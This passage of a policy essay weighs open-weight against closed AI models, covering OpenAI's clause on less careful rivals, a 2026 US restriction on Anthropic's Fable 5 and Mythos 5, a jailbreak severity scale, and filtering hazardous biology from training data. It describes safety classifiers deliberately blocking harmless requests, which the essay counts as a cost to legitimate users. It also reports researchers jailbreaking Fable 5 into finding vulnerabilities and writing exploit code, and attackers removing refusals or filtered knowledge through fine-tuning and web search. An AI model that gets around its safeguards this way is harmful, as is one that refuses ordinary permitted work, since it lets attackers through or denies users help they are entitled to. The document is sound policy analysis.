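Most users also get less out of a model than its score suggests. If a novice can follow only the simplest advice, a model that scores 90 may help them no more than one that scores 80, and the gap between open and closed models hardly matters, though a skilled user could benefit from the full ten-point difference. But closed models' lead might instead matter more to novices than a test with expertly written questions suggests, because newer models handle badly written questions better.

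Finally, safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the model's hacking classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting users' frustration so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. Once an open model can do the same work, attackers can use that model instead, while paying customers still have harmless requests blocked. This is the best argument for relaxing safeguards on abilities that open models have matched, provided the developer keeps monitoring.

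### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI made room for such an adjustment in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote when it announced its new Preparedness Framework. It promised that before doing so it would:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
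- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The line drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). Even so, a powerful open model released by a rival in 2026 would not change the threshold for High capability, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI could rate its own model High and still decide that it needed weaker safeguards than before.

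The promise about overall risk is the most important of the four. In the illustration, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards and still keep this promise if an open model had already caught up, because attackers would gain nothing from the weaker safeguards. If the open model were still behind, weakening them would make attackers more capable. A rival's release would therefore be a reason to relax protection only up to that rival's level.

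OpenAI would find it hard to establish that a rival's model had reached the high-risk level in biology. Chinese developers publish few biology results, and scores for a released model understate what it could do after an attacker trained it further. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the rival's model as aggressively as it trained gpt-oss. Even thorough testing could leave OpenAI unsure whether the model was high-risk.

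The promise to stay more protective is much weaker if it means more protective than the rival. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a classifier or a monitor, so almost any safeguard on a server would meet that standard. The promise would constrain closed developers more when they compete with each other. Two companies cannot each be more protective than the other, so if both kept the promise, they could not keep loosening their safeguards in turn. A company could still loosen its safeguards after a rival that had made no such promise did so.

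OpenAI reportedly moved towards more caution in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it had changed several safety practices because GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking ability and because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may change. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection from training to public release, including sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

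### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government temporarily took two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market in the same week that Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

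Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes it as a licence requirement for exporting either model to any foreign person, including those in the US. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

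The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The restriction was therefore about hacking, and no published account mentions biology as a reason.

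| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | – |
| 12 June | The government restricts them, and Anthropic switches them off | – |
| 13 June | Both unavailable | Z.ai opens the model to subscribers |
| 16 June | Both unavailable | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | Weights public |
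| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Weights public |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Weights public |

The partial clearance letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, but did not mention Fable 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The final letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on its current and future models. The Commerce Department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed,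 according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The two events probably had separate causes. Willison also dates GLM-5.2's first release to 13 June, which left Z.ai less than a day to react to the order. Interconnects found a Saturday launch unusual and had the impression that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of researchers' anger at Anthropic over hidden safeguards.

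### What the restriction achieved

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore use an open model to do what the Amazon researchers had done, even with Fable 5 switched off.

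Anthropic wanted the restriction lifted and ran these tests itself, so its account should be treated with some caution. The government could also have had a broader worry about universal jailbreaks. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak might have given an attacker hacking skills that no open model offered. In that case, removing Fable 5 would have reduced the attacker's ability. Nobody had found such a jailbreak, though Anthropic expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

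To get Fable 5 back into use, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The tighter safeguard thus inconvenienced legitimate users to prevent something that attackers could already do with an open model. The classifier could still make a more serious attack harder if it also weakened related jailbreaks, but Anthropic did not report that effect.

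The episode also showed that governments have more control over closed models than over open-weight ones. An order to one company made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours, but no order could have done the same to GLM-5.2 after 16 June. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Restrictions on closed models may also push customers towards open ones. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch". A business with the same worry could run published weights on its own servers. GLM-5.2, an open model without Fable 5's classifiers and monitoring, appeared in the week the government removed Fable 5. Interconnects argued that Fable 5's absence gave GLM-5.2 time to win customers from the leading American developers.

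### A severity scale that moves with open models

After the restriction, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak would score low on added ability if weaker AI models already offer the same ability.

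This is a sensible way to decide which fault to repair first, since staff should not rush to block something that Kimi K2.7 does freely. But it makes the score depend on other companies' releases. In the illustration, a jailbreak that unlocks 80 points of help is serious when the best open model scores 50 and minor when it scores 80, even though an attacker can do just as much harm with the jailbreak in both cases. If developers or governments used such a scale to decide whether a model was safe to release, the danger could increase while the reported severity fell.

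### The same thresholds for open releases

In the illustration, only limits on open releases would lower the open model's score, and they would also make closed safeguards more effective. If the best open model stayed at 50, safeguards on a closed model that scored 80 would keep their full 30-point effect.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models as "a moving target" without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues proposed shared standards with several tiers and stricter conditions for more advanced models. For the riskiest uses, developers might give the weights only to verified users.

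A restricted release would let selected laboratories study a model and run it on private data. But each would hold a complete copy, and one leak would make the model public. The developer would therefore have to require strong security and limit the number of recipients. That would suit academic biosecurity research better than the small businesses that the July open letter defended.

A common threshold would mainly affect open releases, as would the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed, because developers of open models have nothing equivalent to classifiers. This unequal effect is justified if the danger is real, but a threshold based on weak tests would block useful open models without reducing any risk.

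Developers would also need time to test. Interconnects reported hearing from several laboratories that Chinese developers could upload weights within hours of finishing training, although these developers had since slowed their releases to give hosting companies time to prepare. A few hours are enough to run a set of multiple-choice questions, but retraining the model as an attacker would and testing it again with specialists takes much longer.

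On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. It wanted the rule to apply to all of them so that careful companies would not lose business, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI was concerned with AI that escapes human control, but the same commercial pressure applies to biological safeguards. The rule would fail if one developer with a leading open model stayed outside it, since attackers need only the best model available.

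Its proposal would be difficult for open-weight developers to meet. At the initial threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. An open-weight developer could show this on its own servers before release, but could not monitor anyone else's copies afterwards.

### Whether the thresholds were too low

The written thresholds describe serious dangers, so it is hard to call them too low. OpenAI, for example, defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

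The 2025 safeguards took much less evidence to trigger. Multiple companies added them because tests could not rule out the danger, as Bengio and colleagues also report. A closed model under those safeguards may therefore be below the threshold, and so may an open model that matches it.

Results since then do not settle the matter. The laboratory trial with Opus 4 found no significant benefit for novices, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. A period without a known attack is even weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that open models at this level add no risk or that they have a 5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability of the second possibility falls only from 50 percent to just under 49 percent.

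The case for measuring again is therefore much stronger than the case for raising the thresholds now. A new measurement could also show more danger, as Rodriguez and colleagues expect from a trial with newer models. If a larger trial confirmed this, some open-weight models might already have crossed thresholds that Opus 4 never reached.

Researchers should include open-weight models in the next trial. The result would then apply directly to models that an attacker can download, and it would stay relevant for as long as people used them. Other groups could also repeat the trial with the same model years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed model before the results appear.

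When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept CB-1, a threshold for existing weapons, although open models had advanced. Anthropic did not consider help with such weapons harmless just because it might be available elsewhere.

Safeguards on closed models could still matter most at CB-2. Open models may already be near or past CB-1, so a classifier on one more closed model might change little there. If a closed model reaches CB-2 before any open one, its safeguards could keep people from getting help with novel weapons during the months before open models catch up. Governments would have only that time to decide what to do about those open models.

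### Removing hazardous biology from the training data

Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data, unlike adding a classifier, still has an effect once other people run the model. It would also let developers keep publishing weights, which a strict common threshold would prevent.

Data filtering has succeeded in some models, but the results for gpt-oss were disappointing. However, OpenAI halved several biology-related datasets, which is a poor test of careful filtering because the remaining half may repeat the facts it removed.

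An attacker can try to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the model on hazardous papers. That takes data, money and some expertise, so filtering would stop more people than refusals that a downloaded script can remove. Web search is an easier way around the filter. It accounted for much of the gain when OpenAI made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, and a model with strong general reasoning can read papers it never saw in training. Filtering probably works best against users who don't know what to search for, as is often the case with novices.

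Filtering works less well for ordinary laboratory skills. A vaccine researcher and an attacker both need to keep cells alive, and a developer cannot remove that knowledge without making the model much less useful to biologists. In the laboratory trial, the models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, which a narrow filter would not remove. A broader filter does little harm to a small model that people use mainly for programming, but in a large general model it could drive scientific customers to a competitor.

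Some researchers hope to erase the knowledge after training instead, a method called machine unlearning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that critics have found that such methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent, but they consider it too early to dismiss unlearning and want developers to invest more in it. A convincing test of either method would compare how much a treated model and an otherwise identical untreated one could help an attacker who can use tools such as fine-tuning and web search with both.

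Even a filter that passed this test could not undo earlier releases. Suppose a developer's new open model would have scored 80, and filtering reduces its score to 60. If someone released an unfiltered model last year that scores 70, attackers can still use that model. The filter has kept the highest score available to attackers from rising ten points, and it would have prevented more if the developer of last year's model had used it too.
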